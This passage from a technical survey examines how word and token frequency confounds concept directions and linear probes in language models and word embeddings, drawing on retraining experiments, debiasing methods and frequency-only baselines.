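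The location of the frequency term also changes during training. After 500 steps, Pythia-12B already predicted mostly very common words, although it had only one outlier dimension. Most of the others appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them began to affect accuracy after that. The model evidently favoured common words in some other way at first.

Some neurons adjust the frequency term from one context to the next. A neuron here is one unit of the feed-forward network inside a layer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* identifies such neurons in Pythia-410M with a test that separates their effect on token frequency from their other effects. It starts with the centred log frequencies

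$$\phi_v = \log p_v - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{u} \log p_u,$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Let $\ell$ be the model's scores for all tokens, and $\ell'$ the scores after a neuron is held at its average value. The test then restores the part of the scores that lies along $\phi$:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell' + \frac{(\ell - \ell')\cdot\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi.$$

If holding the neuron fixed changes the loss, but the change mostly disappears with $\tilde{\ell}$, the neuron was acting mainly through token frequency. Several last-layer neurons behaved this way, and similar ones exist in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from an intervention, but it covers only a few neurons in fairly small models.

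When one of the neurons is more active, the model's predictions move closer to the corpus frequencies, even though the neuron lowers the scores of common tokens. The paper's explanation is that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur in the corpus, and lowering their scores corrects this.

These neurons matter for concept probes because they respond to the model's uncertainty, which can also differ between the classes a probe separates. In the earlier example of a truth probe trained on activations at the full stop, the current token is always the same. But if the model is less certain about what follows a false statement, the activations for true and false statements could still differ in how strongly they favour common tokens. This could happen even if the words in both classes were equally common, so comparing word frequencies would not reveal it.

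### The token being read

Researchers often train concept probes on middle layers, where the frequency of the current token is likely to matter more. Evidence on individual coordinates comes mainly from older models. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues examined coordinates 308 and 381 of BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 768 coordinates each. They compared the size of each coordinate at a token's position with the token's frequency in a reconstruction of BERT's training data.

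Both coordinates correlated with frequency much more strongly than random coordinates did, but in different layers. Coordinate 308's correlation was strong in the first layers and weakened towards the last. Coordinate 381's was close to zero in the first and last layers and highest in layers 4 to 6. Leaving out BERT's special tokens, which are extremely common, did not change the overall pattern. RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, also had one coordinate of each kind.

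BERT depends heavily on coordinates 308 and 381. Disabling both after fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random coordinates had no effect. Deleting coordinates 308 and 381 to protect a probe from frequency would therefore remove much more than frequency information.

The paper's title says that frequency drives the outliers, but the evidence is correlational. Puccetti and colleagues also found outlier dimensions in a Vision Transformer, which processes images and has no word frequencies to encode. Token frequency therefore cannot be the general cause of outlier dimensions, though it may explain why particular outliers in BERT behave as they do.

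Removing the outliers made BERT predict common tokens more often, but it made most of the newer models that Macocco and colleagues studied predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues point out that BERT is a different type of model, since it fills in masked words using the text on both sides, and that the two studies defined outliers differently. The studies also looked at different layers. Most of the last-layer outliers in the newer models were not outliers in earlier layers, so there is little reason to expect them to have the same function as BERT's coordinates 308 and 381.

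BERT also shows that a model can encode the two kinds of frequency in different directions. Kobayashi and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of 0.08 between the bias vector and BERT-base's activations just before the bias is added. They conclude that the frequency adjustment comes from the prediction head and is absent from the activations that reach it.

That conclusion holds for a large constant component along this direction, but it does not rule out smaller differences. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so 0.08 is small but above chance. Averaging also hides any variation in the cosine between groups of tokens, which would affect a difference of means. The current token's frequency could still be encoded along other directions, as coordinates 308 and 381 suggest.

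The best evidence on whether models that predict the next token encode the current token's frequency is still the regression by Wang and colleagues on two Pythia models. Unlike the embedding study, it used held-out tokens. Pythia is from 2023, and the newest models in any of these measurements are OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, for which the evidence covers only the last layer. It is therefore unclear whether models released in 2026 encode the current token's frequency as strongly, although the theoretical argument about output scores applies to them too.

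Frequency can also affect how much a word's activations vary, and a frequency direction does not capture this effect. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) trained linear classifiers to identify a word from its BERT activation in one sentence, with one training example per word. They tested 24,000 words in groups of 1,000. The classifiers were wrong 40% of the time for words that occurred more than 10 million times in BERT's training data, but 3% of the time for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times.

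One reason is that the activations of common words are more spread out. Zhou and colleagues measured the smallest sphere that contains ten activations of the same word in different sentences, and its radius had a correlation of 0.63 with log frequency. Another possible reason is that common words tend to have more meanings. The error rate was 34% for words with more than ten dictionary senses and 4% for words with only one, so the effect of frequency itself may be smaller than it appears.

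In the linear model, this means the noise $\varepsilon$ is larger for common words. If the counterexamples are more common than the examples, the two classes have different amounts of noise, which violates the Fisher discriminant's assumption that they share a covariance. The larger noise could also make a concept harder to read for common words than for rare ones, even if the model represents it equally well for both. This would work against the effect described earlier, in which a model learns a concept less well for words that are rare in its training data.

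The same problem can affect names. In BERT-base, the average radius of the spheres for African country names was 85% of that for North American country names, and the model represented African and South American countries as more alike than European and North American countries. A probe that compares places could pick up this difference in spread even if each name were a single token.

### A high correlation can go with a small tilt

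These measurements show that some activations and embeddings encode frequency, but none of them involves a concept direction. A correlation between a direction's scores and log frequency depends on the noise as well as on $b$, so it does not determine the size of $b$.

In the previous section's worked example, the difference of means has a cosine of only 0.64 with the concept, and scores on the frequency direction have a correlation of 0.85 with log frequency. If $b$ were 0.1 instead of 2 and the standard deviation of the noise along the frequency direction were 0.04 instead of 1, the correlation would rise to 0.89, but with the same gap between the lists the cosine with the concept would be 0.998. Frequency is slightly easier to decode in the second case but barely affects the concept direction. To predict the tilt, a researcher would have to report how far activations move when frequency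 changes, in the same units as the gap between the two classes.

A model can also encode frequency without using it for the task at hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this in Pythia models with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of the sequence again, and has to continue it. The words in each prompt came from one of four frequency bands, which together cover roughly a 150-fold range. The researchers took the activation at the final position of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another band. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output then followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time. This rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points when both prompts came from the same band.

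Activations from common and rare words were therefore interchangeable for copying, even though a probe can read token frequency from Pythia's activations. Copying doesn't require knowing what the words mean, so the result might not carry over to concepts such as formality or truth. The test also left out the rarest words. Still, the result shows that finding a frequency direction doesn't justify assuming that the model relies on it for a particular task.

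### When frequency decides whether a direction exists

So far, frequency has been something that a concept direction might pick up by mistake. It may also determine whether there is a direction to find. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. After "Miles Davis plays the", a model predicts "trumpet" through many nonlinear steps, but for some relations a single linear map gives nearly the same result. If $s$ is the activation at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and $o$ is the final activation that produces "trumpet", the map has the form

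$$o \approx W s + b_r,$$

where $W$ and $b_r$ are the same for every musician. The researchers estimated both from eight examples of each relation.

The researchers tested each map by using it to edit the activation at the subject, for example to change the model's output for Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar. The map's causality score is the share of edits that succeeded. The researchers also counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, using the training data of two OLMo models. For GPT-J, they used document counts for the whole corpus.

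For OLMo-7B, the average causality score exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it applied at every stage of training the researchers checked, so a relation that was common in the early data could have a good linear map long before training ended.

In the OLMo models, causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59).

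The threshold is not a strict requirement, as the earlier summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* implies. Merullo and colleagues say that linear maps form consistently, but not exclusively, above it. They did not change any training data, so frequent relations, such as a country and its largest city, may be easier to represent for reasons other than frequency. It is also hard to separate a linear map from knowledge of the facts, since causality and accuracy usually rise together.

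However, a model can know a set of facts without a single linear map that accounts for them. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the linear map for this relation had a causality score of only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together 21 times on average. A linear probe's failure on rare facts is therefore weak evidence that the model does not know them.

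Merullo and colleagues also used the relationship in reverse. They trained a regression model on OLMo-7B that used how well the linear maps worked to predict how often an object such as "The Beatles" occurs in the training data. On GPT-J, 65% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for a version that used only the language model's output probabilities and accuracy. Individual predictions could be far off. The true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

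When a researcher compares probes across relations or groups of people, a lower score for the less familiar group could thus reflect a weaker linear representation, even without a frequency direction. Matching the groups on how common each name is would not rule this out, because two common names can still rarely appear together.

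## Experiments that change a word's frequency and keep its meaning

In ordinary text, common and rare words differ in meaning as well as in frequency, so a correlation between word vectors and counts could be due to either. To separate the two, a researcher can edit the training text so that a word occurs more or less often but in the same kinds of context, retrain the model, and check whether the word's vector, or a concept direction computed from it, has moved. If the edit changes little else and the movement is larger than the usual variation between training runs, frequency must have caused it.

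Nearly all experiments of this kind use static word embeddings, because a desktop computer can train them in hours or days.

### Pseudowords with graded frequencies

Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, trained word vectors on 482 million words of Wikipedia, using a version of word2vec that predicts each word from its neighbours. They replaced each occurrence of a word such as "squad" with an invented pseudoword, choosing SQUAD_1 with a probability of about one half, SQUAD_2 with a probability of about one quarter, SQUAD_3 with one eighth, and so on. Because the choice was random, the pseudowords appeared in roughly the same contexts and differed only in frequency. "Squad" occurs 24,872 times, which gives about 12,400 occurrences of SQUAD_1 and about 200 of SQUAD_7, the rarest pseudoword above the minimum count of 128.

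They did this for eight randomly chosen words and for "the". In all nine families, the vector's direction changed gradually with frequency. The vectors of more frequent pseudowords were also longer, but most applications rescale all vectors to the same length, so the change in direction matters more for concept axes.

At least part of the change was systematic. In the family of 18 pseudowords for "the", the rarer a pseudoword was, the more closely its vector pointed in the direction of THE_18, the rarest. Noise may explain some of the change, since a rarer pseudoword gets less training and a smaller sample of contexts, but independent noise would make the rare pseudowords less similar to everything, including one another.

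Wilson and Schakel also inserted a meaningless token, VOID, at random positions until it made up 0.5% of the text, and then split it into a family in the same way. Because VOID can occur next to anything, its contexts carry no information, so any change in its direction with frequency would have nothing to do with meaning. The result is unclear. VOID_7 to VOID_13 were almost perpendicular to one another, which Wilson and Schakel attribute to too little training, although VOID_7 must have occurred about 19,000 times. For the more frequent VOID_1 to VOID_6, they describe the direction as changing smoothly with frequency in one passage and as constant in another.

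The pseudoword experiments help explain an earlier result about real words. In *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015) trained a logistic regression to tell rare words from frequent ones using only their vectors, rescaled to length 1. They tested 50-dimensional vectors from six embedding methods and varied the boundary between "rare" and "frequent" from 100 to 50,000 occurrences. The classifier did better than chance for every method, and for two of them, including GloVe, its accuracy was nearly 100% at boundaries up to 1,000 occurrences.

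That classifier compared different words, so it might have recognised rare words by their meaning, for example because many of them are technical terms. Schnabel and colleagues argue against this by comparing GloVe with word2vec. The two did best on tests of word meaning but differed greatly in how much information about frequency their vectors contained, so the difference is unlikely to come from the language itself. The pseudowords are more direct evidence, because frequency changed a vector's direction even within a family that shared the same contexts. However, Wilson and Schakel did not test whether the vectors of different families moved in the same direction, which they could have done by running the rare-word classifier on the pseudowords.

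Schnabel and colleagues also found that the classifier's direction turned gradually as they raised the boundary. A single frequency direction may therefore fit one part of the frequency range better than another.

### Doubling the count of "boy"

Social scientists use static embeddings to measure stereotypes in large collections of text. They subtract the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", or average over several such words, and treat the result as a gender axis. The score of a word such as "nurse" on this axis should reflect the contexts in which the word appears.

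Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, suspected that word frequency tilts this axis. They trained GloVe, which fits vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other, on a billion words of English text. They then trained it again with every sentence containing "boy" included twice, which doubled the word's count without changing its contexts. The length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". The cosines between the boy–girl vector and other gender differences, such as she–he, also changed noticeably. Doubling "daughter" had a similar effect on its pair.

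On its own, this is fairly weak evidence. A change in length does not change an axis's direction, and the paper shows the changes in cosine only as a coloured grid. GloVe also starts from random values, so retraining it on the same text would move the vectors somewhat, but Wang and colleagues do not report how much. The pairs whose counts stayed nearly the same give only a rough idea of this variation.

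### Gender scores in shuffled text

A stronger test removes meaning from the text. For *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) made five versions of the April 2021 English Wikipedia (about 1.7 billion tokens), each with all its words in random order. Every word keeps its count but loses its contexts, so "nurse" has no special connection with "she" or "he". A sound measure of gender association should give every word a score close to zero on these texts.

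The score they tested compares a word $x$ with a list $A$ of eight female words, such as "she", "woman" and "daughter", and a list $B$ of eight male ones:

$$\text{score}(x) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(x, a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(x, b).$$

Writing each cosine as an inner product of vectors rescaled to length 1, marked with hats, gives

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{x} \cdot \left(\underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\hat{a} - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\hat{b}\right),$$

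which is a score on a difference of means. It therefore has the weakness described earlier. Suppose that a word's vector is $c\,u + b f\,v$ with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular, and measure log frequency $f$ from the vocabulary's average, so that it is positive for common words and negative for rare ones. Ignoring noise and the rescaling, the score becomes

$$c\,\Delta c + b^2 f\,\Delta f.$$

The second term depends only on frequency. In the Wikipedia corpus, the average base-10 log frequency is 5.45 for the female words and 5.94 for the male words, so $\Delta f$ is about −0.5, a threefold difference in frequency. The formula then predicts that common words lean male and rare words lean female, whatever they mean. Shuffling eliminates the first term and leaves the second.

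On each shuffled corpus, Valentini and colleagues trained GloVe and skip-gram, the version of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours from the word. They grouped the words by frequency and calculated each group's effect size by dividing its mean score by the standard deviation. By convention, an effect size of about 0.8 is large. Common words had male-leaning scores with both methods, and the effect was large for words with about 10,000 occurrences or more. Rare words had female-leaning scores with GloVe, as the formula predicts, but slightly male-leaning scores with skip-gram.

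Ordinary text gives similar results. In GloVe vectors pretrained on Wikipedia and news, roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned male with large effect sizes, and less common words leaned female with medium to large ones. In word2vec vectors pretrained on Google News, the 100 most common words leaned strongly male. Valentini and colleagues also found a link between frequency and gender score when they trained both kinds of vectors on unshuffled Wikipedia. Some of this link could be real, because common words might occur in more male contexts, but experiments on shuffled corpora can't measure how much.

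A measure that doesn't use vectors gives some idea. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur near each other with what their separate frequencies would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(x, A) = \log \frac{P(x, A)}{P(x)\,P(A)}.$$

Here $P(x, A)$ is the probability of finding $x$ near any word in $A$. If one subtracts the PMI with the male words from the PMI with the female words, $P(x)$ cancels:

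$$\text{PMI}(x, A) - \text{PMI}(x, B) = \log \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)}.$$

The result measures how much more likely $x$ is to appear near a female word than near a male one. The frequencies of the two lists don't affect it either, because each probability is conditional on its list.

In the unshuffled Wikipedia, this measure showed no clear relation to frequency, which suggests that much of the pattern in the vector-based scores was an artefact. The comparison isn't conclusive, because PMI counts only words that occur near each other and so misses a word that appears in the same kinds of sentence as "she" but rarely near it. PMI also leaned slightly male at every frequency, even in shuffled text, so it has some error, and it is noisy for rare words.

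The distortion arises because two common words have more similar vectors, on average, than other pairs of words. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) found this by comparing random pairs of words in GloVe, skip-gram and FastText, a variant of word2vec that also uses pieces of words. The pattern remained after shuffling, and the two largest principal components of the shuffled vectors closely followed frequency. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of settings tested, which included different window sizes. Since "he" is more common than "she", other common words tend to end up closer to "he".

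### Making "he" rare

The same paper contains the clearest evidence that frequency can change a measurement of meaning. The researchers reduced the gender axis to one word on each side, "she" and "he", and deleted random sentences containing "he" from the Wikipedia text. This cut "he" from about 12 million occurrences to 1 million, then 100,000, then 10,000, while "she" stayed above 3 million. They trained all three methods on each version and scored 4,384 words from the Glasgow Norms, which are human ratings of words for gender association and other qualities.

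In the original text, $\Delta f$ is −0.52. With 10,000 occurrences of "he", it is +2.52, so the frequency term should change sign and become almost five times as large. The GloVe results roughly matched this prediction. As "he" became rarer, the scores of words with more than 100,000 occurrences moved towards the female end, and those of words with fewer than 10,000 moved towards the male end. This happened whether people had rated a word as male, female or neutral. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler".

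The other two methods do not fit the formula as well. With skip-gram, only the scores of very common words changed much. With FastText, words of every frequency moved towards the female end until all groups had female scores on average, so a positive score no longer meant that a word was unusually female.

Deleting sentences also changes the counts of other words. Many of the deleted sentences contained "his" or described men, so the edited text contains less material about men. That could make some words look more female, but it would not make "lioness" look more male. The shuffled corpora do not have this problem.

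When Valentini and colleagues varied the count of "european" against "african" and of "poor" against "rich", the scores shifted with frequency in much the same way as they had for gender. They also made "she" rare instead of "he". Scores still depended on frequency, but FastText behaved differently than it had when "he" was rare, and they have no explanation for the difference.

These experiments show that changing word frequency alone can shift a claimed semantic axis in static embeddings and even reverse the order of words on it. The reversal required an extreme change, in which "he" became more than a thousand times rarer. But the effects on common words were also large in the shuffled corpora, which kept the natural counts of the gendered words.

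### Double-Hard Debias

If frequency tilts the gender axis, removing that axis from word vectors will not remove gender cleanly. An established method called Hard Debias finds an axis $g$ from ten pairs such as "she" and "he". It then replaces the vector $w$ of each gender-neutral word with $w - (w \cdot g)\,g$, which has no component along $g$. Later work showed that the remaining vectors still reveal which words had been male and which female. Wang and colleagues blamed frequency for part of this failure and added a step before Hard Debias:

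1. Subtract the average vector from every word and compute the principal components.
2. Take the 500 most male and the 500 most female words according to the original axis. Remove one principal component from their vectors, apply Hard Debias, and divide the words into two clusters without using their gender labels. Repeat this for each candidate component.
3. Find the component whose removal leaves the clusters least aligned with gender. For GloVe this was the second component, and for word2vec the eighth.
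4. Remove that component from all words, and then apply Hard Debias.

The table shows results for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. A score of 50% for the clusters would mean they no longer reflect gender. The pronoun gap comes from a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. It is the difference in accuracy (in F1 points) between sentences that match a stereotype about an occupation and sentences that contradict it. The two association tests use effect sizes to measure how strongly male and female names are associated with different topics.

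| Measure | Original GloVe | Hard Debias | Double-Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching gender, 500 words per gender | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| Pronoun gap, first sentence type | 29.0 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Pronoun gap, second sentence type | 15.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Association test, career and family | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| Association test, science and arts | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy on word analogies | 70.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% |

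The extra step helped in some respects without damaging the vectors much. The clustering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the same test to choose the component. The pronoun gap is better evidence, although Hard Debias alone, when applied to all words including gendered ones, reduced the gap on the first sentence type to 10.4. The extra step made almost no difference on the association tests.

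None of these results shows that frequency was the problem. The procedure selects a component by how much its removal reduces gender clustering, and Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the component they removed was related to frequency. They relied on earlier findings that the leading components of word vectors are often related to it. The component could also have contained a part of gender that a single axis does not capture. They could easily have checked for a relation to frequency by correlating the words' scores on the component with log frequency.

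Valentini and colleagues suggest avoiding the imbalance by choosing female and male words with similar average frequencies. Another option is to duplicate documents before training until the counts match. They note that it can be hard to balance all the frequencies at once when each group has several words.

### Similar experiments with transformers

Changing a word's count affects every use of its static embedding. In a transformer, the context and later layers could weaken or strengthen the effect of frequency, so unbalanced counts might tilt a gender direction less than they do in GloVe.

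Wilson and Schakel point out that their method works for any language model, because it changes only the training text. But as of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have changed token frequencies in a transformer's training text, kept the contexts the same, and measured whether a concept direction moves. Several similar studies measure something else.

*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) trained several copies of BERT to isolate the effect of how often a verb occurs, and tested whether BERT predicted the right verb form for a singular or plural subject. BERT's predictions were generally consistent with having learned the rule, but they were less accurate when one form of the verb was much more common than the other in the training text. This shows that changing how often words occur in training affects a transformer's predictions, but it isn't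 evidence about directions in the model's activations.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) does roughly the opposite. In one condition, it replaces each content word with a random one of the same part of speech, so the text keeps its word counts but loses much of its meaning. It then tests how well the trained models' representations match human brain responses to language. This edited text could also serve as a control for concept directions, the way Valentini and colleagues used shuffled text.

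Merullo and colleagues propose editing training data so that facts occur often enough for a linear representation to form, but they did not try this.

The closest match is a small simulation in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026). It uses an artificial language with 48 tokens in 16 groups of three synonyms, which occur in exactly the same contexts but with different frequencies. A small transformer learned to predict the next token from 500,000 examples. After training, the distances between the groups' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, so the embeddings reflected meaning fairly well despite the unequal frequencies.

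Wang also proves that embedding distances match differences in context up to an error of $\sqrt{\epsilon / p}$, where $\epsilon$ is the model's prediction error and $p$ is the probability of the rarer of the two tokens. If $p$ is 100 times smaller, the allowed error is ten times larger. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare tokens, though their embeddings are not necessarily worse.

Even perfect synonyms cannot have identical output embeddings if their frequencies differ. If tokens 1 and 2 fit every context equally well, the ratio of their probabilities is always $p_1/p_2$. In a model without a separate bias for each token, exact prediction then requires

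$$(E_1 - E_2) \cdot h = \log \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

in every context. The difference between the two embeddings encodes frequency and nothing else. Wang measured how far apart the synonyms were, but not whether such differences tilt a concept direction. The simulation would be well suited to this. One could compute the direction between two groups of meanings twice, once with the rarest synonyms from the first group and the most common ones from the second, and once the other way round. If the two directions differed by more than the usual variation between training runs, frequency would be the cause.

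## Comparing a concept direction with word counts alone

Retraining a language model on edited text takes a lot of compute, so most researchers who want to check whether a direction reflects word frequency need a test that takes less. One option is to measure how well a frequency-only baseline does at the same task. This baseline predicts the concept from word counts, without using the model's activations. For adjective intensity, it can rank the words from most to least common and treat the rarest as the strongest. It can also be a regression or a classifier with log frequency as its only input.

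The comparison is fair only if the baseline and the probe are scored on the same test items with the same metric. A fitted baseline should also use the probe's training words. The researcher has to decide whether rare words count as strong or weak from those training words, or from a reason given in advance. If the researcher picks whichever order scores better after seeing the test results, the baseline will almost always beat chance.

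How good a score looks depends on the baseline. In the earlier two-direction example, the difference of means classified 69% of words correctly. This is 19 points above chance but only 4 points above the 65% that log frequency alone achieves.

### Adjective intensity

Garí Soler and Apidianaki used three datasets of adjective scales that people had ordered by intensity, such as "damp", "moist" and "wet". They put every adjective on a scale into the same ten sentences, so that context could not affect the result. To build an intensity direction, they took the difference between BERT's vectors for the most extreme and the mildest adjective on each scale in one dataset, and averaged these differences. They then ranked the adjectives in another dataset by cosine similarity with this direction. When building the direction, they left out any scale whose mildest or most extreme word also occurred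 in the test dataset.

The table compares directions from BERT and word2vec with two baselines, a word's frequency in Google's web text and its number of dictionary senses. The second is included because mild adjectives tend to have more meanings. Each cell gives the share of adjective pairs ordered correctly, followed by the average rank correlation within scales. The BERT figures are the best results with sentences from web pages. Sentences from image captions gave a slightly higher best accuracy on Wilkinson, 93.4%.

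| Dataset | Pairs | BERT direction | word2vec direction | Frequency | Number of senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMelo | 548 | 64.6% / 0.51 | 63.3% / 0.44 | 57.5% / 0.28 | 49.3% / 0.17 |
| Crowd | 330 | 73.9% / 0.75 | 65.7% / 0.54 | 60.6% / 0.45 | 65.8% / 0.60 |
| Wilkinson | 61 | 91.8% / 0.84 | 80.3% / 0.64 | 75.4% / 0.52 | 72.1% / 0.58 |

BERT beats frequency by 7 to 16 percentage points. The true lead is probably somewhat smaller, because the BERT figures come from whichever of its 12 layers scored best on the test, while for the counts there was only one score. The word2vec directions, which have no layers to choose from, beat frequency by only 5 or 6 points. On Crowd, the word2vec direction did no better than the number of senses, so frequency is not the only simple cue to intensity.

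The direction's lead over frequency also depends on how the direction was made. A BERT direction learned from the Wilkinson scales ordered 58.4% of the DeMelo pairs correctly, barely more than frequency did. Ranking adjectives by their similarity to the most extreme word on the same scale gave a rank correlation of 0.49 on Crowd, against 0.50 for frequency.

They then used the rankings to interpret indirect answers to 123 questions. If someone asks "Was it a good ad?" and the reply is "It was a great ad", the reply means yes, because "great" is at least as strong as "good". The BERT directions gave the right interpretation 67% to 74% of the time, and the frequency ranking did so 59% of the time. But frequency is easy to beat on this task, since always guessing yes was right 69% of the time.

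The results are less consistent in other languages. In *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) translated the DeMelo and Wilkinson datasets into French, Spanish and Greek and repeated the test with BERT-type models for each language. The table compares the best accuracy among these models' directions with the accuracy of frequency.

| Language | DeMelo, direction | DeMelo, frequency | Wilkinson, direction | Wilkinson, frequency |
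|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.1% | 57.5% | 91.8% | 75.4% |
| French | 61.0% | 60.2% | 70.1% | 56.7% |
| Spanish | 67.0% | 58.5% | 81.4% | 57.6% |
| Greek | 58.9% | 59.6% | 75.0% | 67.6% |

On DeMelo, the French direction beat frequency by about five pairs out of 590, and the Greek direction lost by about four out of 557. Ties may partly explain these results, since at least two adjectives are equally strong in 58% of the French DeMelo scales, and ranking by cosine or frequency almost never produces a tie.

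The 2021 study also tested whether the English intensity direction could separate scalar adjectives, which have degrees, from relational ones such as "wooden" and "chemical", which do not. A classifier using frequency alone was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the intensity direction. The test used the absolute value of the cosine, so very common and very rare words would both score high even on a pure frequency direction. The intensity direction's lower accuracy therefore does not show that it contains little frequency information.

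Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) reused the three English datasets in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity Pragmatics*, testing BERT and RoBERTa models of two sizes. They gave the model all the adjectives on a scale at once, as in "good great wonderful awesome", rather than sentences, and averaged over ten random orders. With this input, a BERT-base direction correctly ordered 96.7% of the Wilkinson pairs, and a RoBERTa-large direction 75.2% of the Crowd pairs.

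Their study has no word-frequency baseline. It does use Google counts, but only in a separate test based on prompts, which compares how often phrases such as "good but not awesome" and "awesome but not good" occur. These phrase counts were right for only 31% of pairs on DeMelo, 22% on Crowd and 44% on Wilkinson, probably because many of the phrases never occur. Treating them as a frequency baseline would overstate the RoBERTa direction's lead on Crowd, which is 53 points over the phrase counts but about 15 over the word frequencies from the 2020 study.

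### Complexity, formality and imageability

Frequency is a stronger baseline when the concept is word complexity, because people tend to find rare words complex. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) built a complexity direction from five pairs of words, such as "work" and "employment", and a formality direction from five other pairs, such as "test" and "verify". They then checked how often two words had the same order along each direction as in human ratings.

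For complexity, word frequency alone ordered 65% of pairs correctly, while the concept directions ordered 69% to 74% correctly, depending on whether the vectors came from GloVe, BERT or RoBERTa. For formality, frequency ordered 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 73% for the GloVe direction and only 64% for the BERT direction.

Frequency even helped predict properties of objects, such as the size of animals and the cost of clothes. It averaged 58%, compared with 57% to 64% for the directions. Erk and Apidianaki say it is not entirely clear why frequency helps here.

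A direction that does worse than frequency may be badly fitted. Erk and Apidianaki also learned directions from human ratings alone, without the word pairs, and these scored only 51% to 59% on complexity and formality. When they fitted such directions to the object ratings, the fit was perfect even after they scrambled the ratings. A method flexible enough to fit scrambled ratings perfectly can miss a concept that the vectors encode.

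Erk and Apidianaki point out that frequency was also a strong baseline for complexity and formality in earlier work. The word-pair directions lead by 4 to 9 points on complexity, but even this lead is hard to interpret, because frequency may be part of complexity, just as it is part of familiarity.

The strength of a frequency baseline also depends on the corpus that supplies the counts, as Wu and Bruch (2025) found in *Uncovering Visual-Semantic Psycholinguistic Properties from the Distributional Structure of Text Embedding Space*. They estimated words' imageability, or how easily a word evokes a mental picture, and concreteness, or how far it refers to something people can perceive. Their method turns a large collection of image captions into vectors, finds the captions closest to a word, and calculates how many of them have their own nearest neighbour in the same group, so it does not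 use a direction. The idea is that an imageable word such as "beach" appears in a narrow range of contexts, so the captions around it form a tight cluster.

The best version of this measure had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of imageability and 0.58 with ratings of concreteness. Word frequency in the captions had correlations of 0.23 to 0.34 with imageability and 0.25 to 0.35 with concreteness, depending on the caption collection. These frequency correlations were stronger than Wu and Bruch expected, because an earlier study had found no correlation using the Brown Corpus, a general collection of English text.

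They attribute the difference to the captions. People write captions about things they can see, so a word like "banana" is common in captions partly because bananas are visible. Caption frequency therefore partly measures the concept itself.

The word-count baseline is good for showing that a method beats a simple alternative. It is less suitable for testing whether a model's vectors reflect token frequency, because the embedding models were also trained on many other kinds of text.

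The baseline also covers fewer words. The smallest caption collection contains 28.7% of the words with concreteness ratings, while Wu and Bruch's measure gives every word a score. The two correlations are directly comparable only if they use the same words.

### A baseline made of metadata

The same reasoning applies to cues other than frequency. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a developer's system instruction and the user's instruction, such as when one asks for JSON and the other for plain prose. They wrote 41 such conflicts and trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict which instruction the model would follow.

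For Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes. The researchers also trained a classifier without the activations. Its only inputs were which conflict the prompt contained, the style of each instruction, and which of the two demands was in the system instruction. It still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80, because some conflicts usually end the same way.

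The metadata baseline takes no word counts as input. Each conflict has its own wording, so knowing the conflict may give some information about how common the words are, but the study doesn't measure this. Its result therefore doesn't show how well a frequency-only baseline would perform.

Chance can be the wrong reference point for a probe's accuracy. A difference-of-means probe scored 0.81, well above the chance level of 0.50 but only one point above the score from metadata alone. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this, since it brought accuracy down to about 0.50.

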